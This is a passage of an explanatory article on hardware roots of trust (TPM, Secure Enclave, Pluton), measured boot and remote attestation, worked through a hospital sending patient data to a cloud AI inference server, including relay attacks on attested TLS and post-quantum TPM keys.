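# Hardware Roots of Trust (TPM, Secure Enclave, Pluton) and What Measured Boot Leaves Unverified at Run Time

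## What a hardware root of trust does and who relies on it

A hardware root of trust is a protected part of a computer that holds secret keys. It can give a remote party signed evidence of which device the computer is and which software it started with, a process called attestation. The best-known kind is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor that Windows 11 requires. Apple builds its own, the Secure Enclave, into its phones and computers. Microsoft designed Pluton, which chip makers build into a PC's main processor.

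Suppose a hospital wants an AI model to read its patients' scans and notes. The model runs on an inference server, a machine that answers requests with an already trained model. A cloud company owns the server, and nobody from the hospital will ever see it. Before sending anything, the hospital wants proof that the server runs the software both sides agreed on, and not a copy altered to write every record to somebody else's disk. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives nearly the same case as a reason to want attestation, with a healthcare system that refuses to transmit records to a machine not known to be in a good state. The document is RFC 9334 of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardises internet protocols.

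A remote checker can't establish that a server is sound just by asking it, because the reply comes from the server's operating system, and whoever controls the operating system controls the reply. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) argues that reliable attestation is close to hopeless without hardware support, because a corrupted system would give the checker the same answer as a sound one. At least part of the evidence has to come from something the operating system cannot rewrite.

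### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a fixed-length number, which is 256 bits long for the common SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. A 32-byte hash is therefore enough to recognise a disk image of many gigabytes. A measurement is a hash of code or configuration taken for later comparison with an expected value.

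A measurement identifies software. It carries no information about whether the software is any good. The Trusted Computing Group, in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), concedes as much: a software hash becomes meaningful only once somebody ties it to something real, such as an audit. (The group is the industry consortium that writes the TPM specification.)

A digital signature needs a pair of keys. The private key produces the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. If the private key never leaves a chip, a valid signature shows that the chip signed the message, though the message can still be false.

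The hospital also needs a certificate, a signed statement about a key, to know whose public key it has. A TPM's manufacturer, for example, signs a statement that a certain public key belongs to a genuine TPM. The hospital checks this signature with the manufacturer's own public key, which it must have obtained earlier by some other route. Birkholz and colleagues call a key that the checker stores in advance a trust anchor. The chain of checks ends at this key, so the hospital has to decide whether to trust the manufacturer.

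### The roots of trust for measurement, storage and reporting

The Trusted Computing Group, in its *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), defines roots of trust as elements that one has to trust "because misbehavior is not detectable". If the component that takes the very first measurement supplied a false value, nothing beneath it could catch the error. The group requires three such roots in a trusted platform:

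| Root of trust for | What it does | Which part does it on a PC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement | Takes the first hash and sends it to storage | The processor, running the first firmware code after a reset |
| Storage | Keeps hashes and keys where other software cannot tamper with them | The TPM |
| Reporting | Signs statements about the stored hashes | The TPM, with a key that it protects |

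The TPM, often called *the* root of trust, is the root of trust for storage and reporting but not for measurement. It collects nothing itself and relies on another component to send it values. On a PC, that component is the firmware, the built-in software that runs before the operating system. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, the documentation of a widely used open-source firmware, assigns the roles this way. A genuine TPM with a valid certificate will therefore sign whatever hash a corrupted firmware sends it.

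Some machines therefore start the chain lower down. With Intel's Boot Guard, a small Intel module can measure or verify the first block of firmware, so the firmware no longer has to check itself. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) includes the first code, the computing engine that runs it, and the physical connections between them in the root of trust for measurement. The hospital therefore still has to trust hardware in another company's building, including some of the wiring on a motherboard.

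Nobody can establish from outside that a root of trust is behaving properly, so trust in it rests on information about how its manufacturer built it, which certificates provide. One certificate may identify the TPM's maker and the level of security evaluation the chip passed. Another, from the maker of the whole computer, may provide assurance that the TPM is properly installed in a compliant machine. Birkholz and colleagues define "roots of trust" in much the same way, using the term mostly for components that somebody has to vouch for because no evidence about them exists.

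### Secure boot blocks and measured boot records

A computer starts in stages. The firmware loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel starts everything else. Each stage can inspect the next one before running it.

Under secure boot, each stage runs the next only if it has an accepted signature. Microsoft's *What is Secured-core server?* describes the PC version, in which the firmware checks the signature of each boot component, including firmware drivers and the operating system, and hands over control only if the signatures are valid.

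Measured boot records what loads at startup but doesn't block any of it. Each stage hashes the next one, records the hash in the TPM, and hands over control regardless of the result. The hashes go into Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), which software can extend with new hashes but never set directly. According to the Trusted Computing Group, a platform may enter any state, including an insecure one, but must report that state accurately. The distinction between measured boot and secure boot dates from the first years of the technology. *Secure Boot and Authenticated Boot Processes*, from the book *Trusted Computing Platforms*, calls measured boot "authenticated boot" and explains that it can end in any state, while secure boot cancels startup on a mismatch.

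Suppose the hospital's server starts an eighteen-month-old kernel with a known security hole. The vendor signed that kernel, so secure boot lets it run unless somebody has since revoked it. Measured boot records which kernel started, and the hospital can use that record to decide not to send data to the server. If an intruder instead installs an unsigned kernel, secure boot halts the machine. Measured boot alone would let the kernel start, and a hospital that never checked the record would send its data to the compromised server.

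Another drawback of secure boot is that a remote customer can't see it happen. The server's owner might have switched it off or added their own key to the accepted list. Measured boot helps here because the firmware also measures the secure-boot settings. In TianoCore's firmware, one PCR covers whether secure boot is on, the lists of accepted and forbidden signatures, and the entry that allowed each program to run.

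Measured boot takes more work to use because someone has to know which hashes are acceptable, and every software update changes them. Recording who signed the code, as well as its hash, makes this easier, since a vendor's identity changes far less often than its software. But the signer's identity alone doesn't distinguish a vulnerable version from a reputable vendor's other releases. The Trusted Computing Group suggests recording both the signer and the hash where revocation matters.

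### Attester, verifier and relying party

RFC 9334 supplies the standard names for the roles involved. The attester, here the inference server, produces the evidence. The verifier compares that evidence with reference values, which are the measurements it expects from approved software, and issues a result. The relying party, here the hospital, acts on the result by releasing the key to its encrypted records only to a server that passes. The verifier relies on an endorser, usually the manufacturer, to vouch for the hardware, and on whoever supplies the reference values.

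With a TPM, a simple version of the exchange goes like this:

1. The verifier picks an unpredictable number, called a nonce, and sends it to the server.
2. The server's TPM signs the chosen PCR values together with the nonce. The signed statement is a quote.
3. The server sends back the quote, a log of the individual measurements, and the certificate for the signing key.
4. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, and then compares the measurements with its reference values.
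5. The verifier signs a result, and the hospital releases the key or keeps it.

The nonce prevents replay because an old quote cannot contain a number the verifier has only just picked. Without it, a dishonest operator could save a quote from a clean start, restart the server with altered software, and keep presenting the old quote for as long as the signing key remained valid. Birkholz and colleagues describe two alternatives. A signed timestamp saves a round trip but needs a trustworthy clock, which many protected environments lack. Alternatively, a third party can periodically send both sides a new identifier, and the attester includes the latest one in its evidence.

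A nonce shows only that the signature is recent. If the server last started in March, a quote it signs today over today's nonce still carries March's boot measurements. Intel warns in the documentation for its attestation service that an updated operating system kernel therefore goes unmeasured until the machine reboots. Evidence that is current when the TPM signs it may also be out of date a moment later. RFC 9334 treats this as a race condition that is always possible, and calls only for the evidence to be recent enough for the party that uses it.

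It also matters who runs the verifier and how the verdict reaches the customer. In RFC 9334's background-check model, the server gives its evidence to the hospital, which forwards it to the verifier and gets a verdict back. In the passport model, the server fetches the verdict itself and can show the same one to all its customers. This saves work, but customers who are shown a reused verdict are relying on an older one.

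In both models the hospital has to trust the verifier. If the cloud company runs it, the hospital is taking the company's word about its own machine. Birkholz and colleagues allow the relying party to require that the verifier itself be attested first, which helps against malware on the verifier but not much against a dishonest owner who sets its policy. The Trusted Computing Group raises a harder case, in which a government compels a cloud provider to deploy a compromised build. An opaque hash doesn't help the customer then, because the provider can declare the compromised build to be the approved one. A hospital worried about this needs a verifier outside the provider's control and reference values for code that somebody independent has examined.

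### Who acts on the evidence

Many relying parties are closer to the machine than the hospital is. According to Microsoft, BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, uses the TPM to ensure that a disk decrypts only if the system booted as expected. In this arrangement, called sealed storage, the TPM withholds the key unless the PCRs hold the right values. The check needs no remote verifier, and it either succeeds or fails, with no log to interpret. Employers also rely on the TPM. Microsoft's *Control the health of Windows devices* describes laptops that send TPM-protected boot data to a remote service, so that the employer's management software can request proof of a device's health.

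Cloud companies check their own fleets this way. According to Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation*, every host in its Azure cloud has to pass attestation before it may touch customer data or workloads. The service confirms, among other things, that secure boot is active with the right key lists and that debugging is off. A host that passes receives credentials that only it can unseal. If a host fails, it is cut off from the rest of the fleet and can return only after the cause is investigated. Microsoft owns the attester, runs the verifier and is the relying party. This design is sensible for keeping tampered machines out of its own fleet, but a hospital renting an Azure machine learns little from the check unless Microsoft passes the evidence on.

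The hospital's server may well have a second relying party, the developer of the AI model. RFC 9334 describes a case where a manufacturer releases a model, or the key that decrypts it, only to a device whose protected environment has passed attestation. The server would then have to prove itself to both the hospital, which wants to protect the data, and the developer, which wants to protect the model.

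Attestation protects nothing unless access depends on the result. The Trusted Computing Group points out that a verifier has no effect on security if it only logs attestations and nobody reads the logs. Mistaken enforcement can be expensive, though. AI supercomputers have almost no slack, and the group warns that one bad attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly condemned.

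### From the 1999 alliance to confidential computing

Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft announced the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance on 11 October 1999, in a notice that Metzger forwarded to a mailing list as *Trusted Computing Platform Alliance Invites Companies to Join* (1999). The alliance published its first specification in 2001, and IBM shipped a laptop with hardware based on it the next year. The Trusted Computing Group took over in April 2003. It planned to adopt the alliance's specifications, as Fisher reported in *Trusted Computing Group Forms* (2003). Free-software advocates objected from early on that remote checks of this kind could let vendors decide what people may run on their own computers. The Trusted Computing Group announced TPM 2.0 in 2014 and still revises it. The March 2026 version adds keys and signatures designed to withstand quantum computers,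 as the group described in *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026). The group says more than a billion devices contain its technologies. Meanwhile, processor makers developed confidential computing, which isolates a workload from the rest of the machine in a trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel's SGX protected part of a single program, while AMD's SEV and Intel's later TDX protect a whole virtual machine, so that the cloud company's management software cannot read its memory.

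Confidential computing reduces the number of parties who could get at the hospital's data, but it does much less about flaws in the software it protects. Thomas and colleagues note that Linux inside such a virtual machine is just as vulnerable to malicious input as Linux outside it, and a server may run for months after the boot it attested to. So the hospital has four questions to ask. Their order is fixed because a report on the server's memory is useless if the hospital can't tell which machine signed it or what software gathered the contents.

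1. **Which device is this?** The hospital needs to tie the signing key to one genuine machine, and preferably to the machine it is paying for.
2. **What did it start?** Measured boot addresses this, provided that the first code to run was sound and the verifier knows what to expect.
3. **What state is it in now?** An intruder who alters the kernel in memory leaves every boot measurement as it was.
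4. **What has it done?** Whether the server ran the agreed model on a patient's scan last Tuesday, and whether it kept a copy, are facts about the past that a clean memory today cannot settle.

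## Establishing which device is reporting: TPM, Secure Enclave and Pluton

Every later check depends on the hospital knowing which device produced a signature. The TPM, the Secure Enclave and Pluton each hold a long-lived secret that identifies the chip, and each uses a different key for everyday signing. The hospital therefore needs proof that the two keys belong together and that the chip holding them is in the machine at the other end of the connection. Matching the keys is routine, but in 2026 several products failed to match the chip to the connection correctly.

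### Enrolling a TPM

Each TPM has its own endorsement key (EK), which its manufacturer certifies. *Peacock* (Cochavi Gorelik, Fadlon and colleagues, 2026), a paper about monitoring firmware, notes that a TPM cannot sign quotes with this key. It has to generate a separate attestation key (AK) for that.

This leaves the verifier with a certified key that can't sign quotes and a signing key that nobody has certified. Anyone can generate a key pair in ordinary software, call it an AK and sign invented PCR values with it. Enrolment closes the gap, and a server needs to go through it only once for each AK:

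1. The server asks its TPM to create an AK. The TPM returns the public half and a description of the key's properties.
2. The server sends these to the verifier, along with the EK certificate.
3. The verifier checks the manufacturer's signature on the certificate. It also checks that the description marks the AK as a key that cannot leave its TPM and will not sign outside data dressed up as a quote.
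4. The verifier picks a random secret and encrypts it to the EK. The encrypted package also fixes the AK's name, which is a hash of its public half and its properties.
5. The server passes the package to its TPM. The TPM opens it with the EK and releases the secret only if it also holds the key with that name.
6. The server returns the secret, and the verifier records that this AK and this EK sit in one TPM.

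If the AK were a software key or were in another TPM, the chip with the certified EK would find no matching key at step 5 and would not release the secret. In TPM 2.0, the verifier's half of the exchange uses the MakeCredential command, and the server's half uses ActivateCredential.

In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) write that TPMs sign with attestation keys (AKs) instead of the endorsement key (EK) to protect privacy and to expose the EK as little as possible. The EK normally stays the same for the life of the chip, so a laptop that signed with it would give every service the same permanent identifier. The owner can instead use a different AK for each service, and only whoever ran the enrolment can link them. Rezabek and colleagues write that TPMs derive AKs from the EK, while Cochavi Gorelik and colleagues describe a separately generated key. The second account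 fits the protocol better, because the challenge would be unnecessary if outsiders could check the link between the keys from their public parts.

On a rented server, the permanent identifier that raises privacy concerns elsewhere is what the hospital wants. But the manufacturer's certificate identifies only the chip, not its rack or owner, so someone, usually the cloud company, still has to state which EK belongs to which machine.

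### Discrete, firmware and virtual TPMs

A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the motherboard, and someone who opens the machine can eavesdrop on the wires connecting it to the processor. heise's *Microsoft security controller Pluton is also coming to Intel Core* describes this eavesdropping, known as TPM sniffing, as a basic problem of discrete TPMs. A firmware TPM runs inside a larger chip and exposes no such wires, but its security depends on how well that chip isolates it from everything else running there.

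Cloud customers mostly use a virtual TPM (vTPM). The hypervisor, the program that divides a physical server into virtual machines, gives each virtual machine its own software TPM with its own PCRs. Rezabek and colleagues point out that a compromised host can undermine the vTPM. The vTPM's state also stays with the virtual machine when the provider suspends it or moves it to other hardware, so its key identifies the virtual machine but does not reliably identify the physical server underneath.

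Newer designs, including one from Intel and one from the COCONUT project, run the vTPM inside the part of the virtual machine that the processor protects from the host. This prevents the host from forging the vTPM's reports, but it still doesn't tie the virtual machine to particular host software. A hospital that rents a virtual machine "with a TPM" should ask which kind it is getting.

### The Secure Enclave and Apple's servers

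The Secure Enclave is a separate computer inside the main chip of Apple's devices, with its own processor and encrypted region of memory. Each Enclave has a unique ID (UID), which Apple's *Glossary* defines as a 256-bit AES key that neither firmware nor software can read. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, since the A9 chip, the Enclave has generated this key itself during manufacture and written it into fuses, so neither Apple nor its suppliers ever have a copy.

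The UID is an AES key, and AES uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so the UID has no public half that outsiders could use to check a signature. It protects other secrets on the device. The Enclave identifies itself to outsiders with key pairs, starting with a Silicon Identity Key that it generates and whose public half Apple collects and certifies at the factory. When the owner activates the device, the Enclave proves that it holds this key, and Apple's activation records link the device to a second pair, the User Identity Key (UIK), which signs attestations.

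The Enclave starts from a Boot ROM, code that nobody can change after manufacture. The Boot ROM checks the hash and signature of the Enclave's operating system, sepOS, and if the signature is invalid, the Enclave stays unusable until the next reset. From the A10 on, the Boot ROM also locks the hash of sepOS into a register, and the hardware mixes that hash with the UID to produce certain keys. An altered sepOS would get different keys and could not decrypt data the original had protected. From the A13 on, a separate circuit called the Boot Monitor computes the hash, so even a flaw in the Boot ROM should not let an attacker fake the hash.

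Employers use all this through Managed Device Attestation. Apple's *Attestation process security* gives the steps:

1. The device's operating system asks the Enclave for a key, the attested key, and then for a hardware attestation. The request includes a freshness code, which does the job of a nonce.
2. The Enclave gathers the attested key's public half, identifiers of the chip and main logic board, the boot hashes from the hardware registers, and the freshness code. It signs the whole with the UIK. If it cannot unwrap the attested key it produces nothing, which ties that key to this Enclave.
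3. The device sends the result to Apple.
4. Apple's servers check the signature, trace the UIK through the activation record to the manufacturing record, and compare the component identifiers. If any of this fails, Apple issues no certificate.
5. Where the request asks for software versions, the servers look up the hashes among Apple's own builds. They enter the official version number if they find a match, and otherwise omit the field or leave it blank.
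6. The device gives the certificate to the employer's server.

Apple makes the hardware, keeps the reference values and runs the verifier, so the employer never handles a boot hash. This spares the employer nearly all the work but leaves it with no independent check on Apple's result. A blank version field in the certificate may mean that the device started software Apple doesn't recognise, so a server that ignores blank fields would let those devices in. Apple also copies the freshness code without checking it, so the employer has to check it itself. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests on Apple's own servers, also relies on the Secure Enclave but gives outsiders more to examine.

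### Pluton

Pluton, too, is a separate processor inside a larger chip. *Understanding the Microsoft Pluton security processor* (Sakib, 2025) describes it as having its own core, memory, random number generator and encryption circuits. Code in read-only memory starts first, checks the firmware and loads it into memory that the chip's main cores cannot reach. The main cores communicate with Pluton only through one hardened interface. AMD, Intel and Qualcomm each build the hardware, and Microsoft supplies the firmware. Microsoft lists only PC processors as supporting Pluton in Windows 11, so the hospital is more likely to find it in its doctors' laptops than in the inference server.

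The computer's manufacturer decides what Pluton does. It can serve as the machine's TPM 2.0, in which case enrolment and quotes work as they do for any other TPM. It can instead provide extra key storage alongside a discrete TPM, which then signs the boot quotes. The word "Pluton" on a specification sheet is therefore not enough to tell which chip signs.

For the AMD and Intel Copilot+ PCs released from 2024 onward, Microsoft rewrote the Pluton firmware in Rust on top of Tock OS, an open-source operating system for small chips. Sakib attributes the rewrite to Microsoft's 2019 finding that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it catalogued were memory-safety errors, which Rust mostly prevents. On these machines, the TPM runs as an application on the Tock kernel. Qualcomm's chips instead run Pluton's functions as applications in Qualcomm's own secure processor.

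When the machine powers on, Pluton loads its firmware from the motherboard's flash storage. While Windows starts, Pluton switches to a newer copy if Windows Update has delivered one, and rollback protection blocks old vulnerable versions. A security fix can therefore reach a laptop whose manufacturer no longer supports it, but anyone who relies on a quote from Pluton also relies on whatever firmware Microsoft shipped most recently.

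| | TPM | Secure Enclave | Pluton |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location | Own chip, firmware inside a larger chip, or software on a host | Subsystem of Apple's main chip | Security processor inside an AMD, Intel or Qualcomm chip |
| Signer | The TPM, with an AK | The Enclave, with the UIK, and then Apple's servers | Pluton, with an AK, when it serves as the TPM |
| Contents of the evidence | PCR values and the verifier's nonce | Device identity, attested key, software versions, freshness code | Same as a TPM |
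| Who can verify | Anyone with the manufacturer's certificate and reference values | Apple checks the hardware report, others check Apple's certificate | Same as a TPM |
| Public documentation | Full specification | Detailed overview, exact functions unpublished | Overview and open-source kernel, no complete documentation |

### The vendor's hold over the owner

Much of the distrust of Pluton concerns the last row of the table. According to heise, some experts trust a TPM 2.0 because it does only what its public specification describes. Pluton can do more than that, and Microsoft has not fully documented the additional functions. heise adds that secure updates require Pluton to reach Microsoft's servers without outside interference. Microsoft therefore writes Pluton's firmware and can replace it after someone has bought the laptop.

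Sakib replies that Pluton does not control or intercept code on the main cores or determine which operating system runs. The machine restricts Pluton's access to memory as it does for other devices. Manufacturers can let the owner choose a different TPM in the firmware settings, if the machine has one.

That is a good answer to the fear that the chip itself will block Linux, but it doesn't address the older complaint from free-software advocates, because attestation can restrict owners without blocking any software. A bank can refuse every machine whose quote shows an operating system it dislikes. The owner can still run that system, but must do without the bank. Any TPM gives the bank this power, however well documented the chip is. Apple's arrangement concentrates the power further, because a device that Apple's servers reject can't get its certificate anywhere else.

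The hospital is on the other side of this argument because it wants the server's owner to be unable to lie about what the server runs. No one has found a way to give hospitals that guarantee without also giving it to banks.

### When the signing key gets out

All of this assumes that private keys stay inside the hardware, which has not always held for confidential computing. An Intel program called the quoting enclave signs the report for a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX. The quoting enclave generates its own attestation key, which another Intel enclave certifies with a key specific to the processor, much as a TPM's EK supports an AK.

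Rezabek and colleagues report that attackers with physical access to a machine have extracted attestation keys for Intel's SGX, and that the attacks also affect TDX. The equipment cost less than $1,000. Intel and AMD responded that they do not claim their products resist active physical attacks of this type.

Somebody with such a key can sign a report that passes the verifier's signature checks, even for a machine with no protection at all. The report's value therefore depends on who can get near the hardware. In a large cloud company's data centre, the obstacles are the locks and the staff rules, because the cost is trivial. A valid TDX report is not by itself a reason to send patient records to an unknown operator offering cheap confidential computing from premises nobody has inspected.

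### A genuine report from the wrong machine

In a relay attack, an attacker presents a genuine device's report as its own without stealing the device's key. Suppose a fake server sits between the hospital and the genuine server. The hospital sends a nonce, which the fake server forwards. The genuine server returns a freshly signed report, and the fake server passes it back to the hospital. Because the nonce matches and the measurements are right, the hospital sends its records to the fake server.

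The defence is to bind the report to the encrypted connection. Web connections use a protocol called TLS, which starts with a handshake and then carries the data. In the handshake, the client and server each send one half of a one-time key exchange, from which both compute a shared secret, and the server proves its identity with a certificate and a signature. In attested TLS, the server also puts a value from the connection into a free field of its report (64 bytes long in TDX), so that the hardware signs that value along with the measurements. Designers have to choose which value to use and whether to send the report during or after the handshake.

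Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, examined seven choices for reports sent during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a tool that searches a formal model of a protocol for attacks. Write $ev$ for a report, $x$ for the secret in the session where the client accepted it, and $y$ for the secret in the session where the server issued it. The property they tested was

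$$\forall\, ev, x, y:\ \text{Client}(ev, x) \wedge \text{Server}(ev, y) \rightarrow x = y$$

The party that received the report and the party that produced it must share a session. The researchers tested this for three secrets, in increasing order of strength: the shared secret of the key exchange, the key that encrypts the client's handshake messages, and the key that encrypts its application data. Sardar (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, told the IETF's TLS mailing list that all seven choices failed even for the weakest secret.

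A nonce from the client fails because the fake server can forward it. Some designs use an "early exporter", a value computed from the client's first message, but the fake server has that message too. A hash of the server's public key does better, since the fake server can't finish the handshake without the matching private key. But it fails if the private key leaks through a software bug, or if the operator installed the key from outside and kept a copy. Combinations of these fail for the same reasons.

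The vulnerable implementations included Meta's AI service, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI and a proof of concept from the industry's Confidential Computing Consortium. The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's design without formal methods and missed the relay attack. Cocos AI published an advisory in March 2026 with a severity score of 7.8 out of 10. In September, the company Privasys abandoned attestation during the handshake, according to *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a draft submitted to the IETF by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026). Sardar also co-authored a competing proposal for attestation after the handshake, so he has a stake in the outcome, and the vendors' acknowledgements are stronger evidence than his arguments.

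The danger of a relay attack depends mostly on how easily a server's private key can leak. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that a relay against a well-built design needs such a leak, and that under its assumptions only a physical attack could cause one. Sardar and colleagues dispute this in their draft. Ordinary software inside the virtual machine usually generates the TLS key, so a bug, a badly seeded random number generator or a careless operator can expose it. Their example is a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success. Sardar and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a confidential virtual machine often contains a complete Linux system, including its bugs.

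#### Whether the findings contradict MITRE

*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a public draft led by the US research organisation MITRE, states that attestation after the handshake is secure against relay attacks "(as proven)". In their new findings, Sardar and colleagues broke designs that attest during the handshake. They list no attack on attestation after the handshake and tell developers to switch to it urgently. But their formal analysis covered only attestation during the handshake, and they say only that the later kind "may prevent relay attacks".

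The disagreement is over the minimum in MITRE's framework, which requires the report to contain a commitment to the server's public key and some guarantee of freshness. The framework makes a session-specific value, the TLS exporter, an optional stronger tier. Spina and colleagues argue that the public key is enough because only the holder of the private key can complete the handshake.

That argument fails if the private key leaks, no matter when the report arrives. The fake server uses the leaked key to complete a handshake with the hospital. When the hospital asks for evidence, the fake server forwards the request to the genuine server and returns a report with the right nonce and public key. Binding the report to an exporter value from the finished handshake prevents this. Each end computes the value from the secrets of its own session, and the hospital and the genuine server are in different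 sessions, so their values don't match. Sardar's message also warns that evidence without an exporter binding remains open to relay.

A buyer should therefore ask for attestation that takes place after the handshake and includes an exporter value in the signed report. MITRE's framework requires vendors to disclose when the binding takes place and how they protect the private key, so the buyer can at least see what is missing.

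*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes another approach. Its system attests that the server's half of the one-time key exchange came from inside the protected machine, and it holds back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. A stolen certificate key would then not be enough to impersonate the server, and the operator doesn't need to change any applications.

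#### Diversion and load balancers

Some attested TLS designs send the report in place of the server's ordinary certificate. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that this lets an attacker divert the client to a different server. The client learns what software it has reached but not whose machine is running it. If another company runs the same approved image on the same type of processor, the hospital could connect to that company's server even though every measurement is correct. The obvious remedy is to check the certificate as well as the report.

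Ordinary network equipment can also break the binding without an attacker. Large services often put their servers behind a load balancer that decrypts each request to route it. The hospital's TLS connection then ends at the load balancer, whose key isn't in any report. Spina and colleagues expect this to affect most real deployments. They recommend load balancers that pass encrypted connections through without decrypting them, which is often sufficient for AI inference. Where it isn't, the hospital and the protected machine can set up a second encrypted channel inside the first and bind the report to the inner channel.

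TLS can also resume an earlier session to save time, but the hospital would then rely on the old session's report. Worse, data that a client sends in the first message of a resumed session can be replayed to another server in the same pool, so MITRE's framework tells operators to disable that feature or reject the data.

### Tying a virtual machine to a data centre

Binding a connection to a machine does not show where the machine is, which matters because the extraction attacks require someone to be next to the hardware. TDX and SEV reports certify the processor and the code but contain no evidence of location. Rezabek and colleagues try to supply that evidence by combining two roots of trust. Intel vouches for the processor, and the cloud company vouches for a TPM by issuing the TPM's EK certificate. If the processor and TPM are in the same chassis, the virtual machine is in the cloud company's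 building.

An operator could run the virtual machine on hardware in their own basement and forward every TPM request to an uncompromised rented server. The processor's report and the TPM's quote would both be genuine, but they would come from different machines. Rezabek and colleagues call this a mix-and-match attack and treat two situations separately.

When the cloud company runs the hypervisor and the vTPM, the verifier compares TDX's own measurement registers with PCRs 0 to 7 in the vTPM's quote. Both record the same boot, so they should agree. The comparison can run inside the protected virtual machine and output only a yes or no. Matching values are fairly weak evidence on their own that both records come from the same machine, because two machines that start the same image record the same hashes. According to the paper, PCR 0 isn't distinctive enough either. In this setting, the guarantee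 depends on the cloud company running its vTPMs honestly.

The design for a rented physical server goes further, since the customer there may control all the host software. It works through a chain:

1. At startup, Intel's Trusted Execution Technology measures the firmware, the host kernel and the vTPM program into PCRs 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
2. The physical TPM releases the vTPM's attestation key only when those registers hold the expected values.
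3. The protected virtual machine puts a hash of that key's public half into its own TDX report.
4. The verifier checks the report, the quote and the cloud company's certificate together.

Altering the vTPM program to answer requests from a distant basement would change PCRs 17 and 18, and the attacker would lose the signing key. Rezabek and colleagues built the system on Google Cloud's physical TDX servers and formally proved that it behaves like an idealised TEE that can attest its own location, even when the host software is malicious.

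The proof assumes that the cloud company doesn't tamper with its own hardware. The paper defends this on economic grounds, since a company caught attacking its customers' servers would lose far more than it gained. The proof also assumes that somebody wipes the keys when a server leaves the building. The method doesn't yet extend to AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks comparable registers for measurements after launch. With this method, the hospital trusts a named cloud company instead of an unknown operator, but it has no protection against that company.

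Alternatively, the hospital could take the unique processor identifier in a TDX report and compare it with an authentic list of its provider's machines. This looks simpler, but participants in the IETF discussion have asked how a customer is supposed to get such a list.

### Long-lived keys and post-quantum TPMs

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement, the companies said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, that there is no immediate threat to the public, and that the US government's post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected (Anthropic, 2026).

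The statement does not show that anyone can forge a TPM quote. It names no algorithm, and the labs will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The owner of a TPM therefore cannot test whether its keys are affected. The advice to move to post-quantum standards suggests that the problem lies in the public-key algorithms those standards replace, which include the RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms used in existing TPMs. This inference does not show which of them is weak or by how much.

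It does strengthen the case for planning ahead. Both labs moved their migration from several years away to the first half of 2027. They can do much of that by changing software, while a server's endorsement key (EK) may have to last as long as the server. An attacker who could compute an EK's private half from its public half could pass the enrolment challenge with an AK made in software and impersonate that TPM from anywhere. A break in the signature algorithm would also undermine archived quotes, since nobody could tell a real one from one forged later.

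A flaw in public-key mathematics would not compromise Apple's UID, which is a symmetric key, but it might compromise the key pairs that identify the device to Apple's servers. A boot ROM whose signature check relied on a broken algorithm would be a harder problem, because no update could replace the check. The same would apply to Pluton's read-only code, even though Microsoft can easily update the rest.

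Version 1.85 of the TPM specification, released in March 2026, supports ML-KEM for endorsement keys (EKs) and ML-DSA for attestation keys, according to the Trusted Computing Group. ML-KEM can deliver a secret to the holder of a key but cannot sign anything, so the algorithm itself, as well as policy, prevents a post-quantum EK from doing the attestation key's job. The new EK also protects secrets against an attacker who records traffic now, hoping to decrypt it later.

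A buyer can't tell from a "TPM 2.0" label whether a chip supports post-quantum cryptography. The Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* uses conformance to version 1.07 of the PC profile as the test. That version separates mandatory algorithms from optional ones. It also specifies which ML-KEM endorsement certificates a TPM needs and allows larger messages between the chip and the computer, according to the group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile (PTP) Specification*. Developers can already use the new commands in a software TPM, described in wolfSSL's *Full Release Overview*. Trusted Computing Group president Joe Pennisi expects the industry's full migration to take some time.

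Protecting attestation against quantum attacks requires replacing more than the TPM's keys. A quote signed with ML-DSA is no stronger than the certificates behind it, and if the manufacturer signed those with RSA, an attacker would attack the RSA signature. The processor's own attestation chain and the TLS connection need new algorithms too. An attacker can choose the weakest algorithm the verifier still accepts, and a hospital with ten-year-old machines will be slow to stop accepting the old ones.

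## Measuring the boot and checking the result

Once the hospital knows which machine signed the evidence, it can check what software that machine started. The evidence is a set of numbers from the server's TPM and a log of what produced them. It is easy to check that the numbers match the log, but much harder to know which numbers a healthy server should produce, mostly because firmware vendors don't publish them.

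### From the first firmware code to the kernel

After a reset, a PC's processor runs the first block of firmware. This block is the root of trust for measurement, and the Trusted Computing Group requires that nobody be able to change it except by means the manufacturer controls. On a Linux server, the chain then runs as follows:

1. The first block records its own version and hashes the rest of the firmware.
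2. The firmware sets up the hardware. It hashes any drivers that come from elsewhere, such as those stored on plug-in cards, before running them.
3. The firmware hashes the bootloader and runs it.
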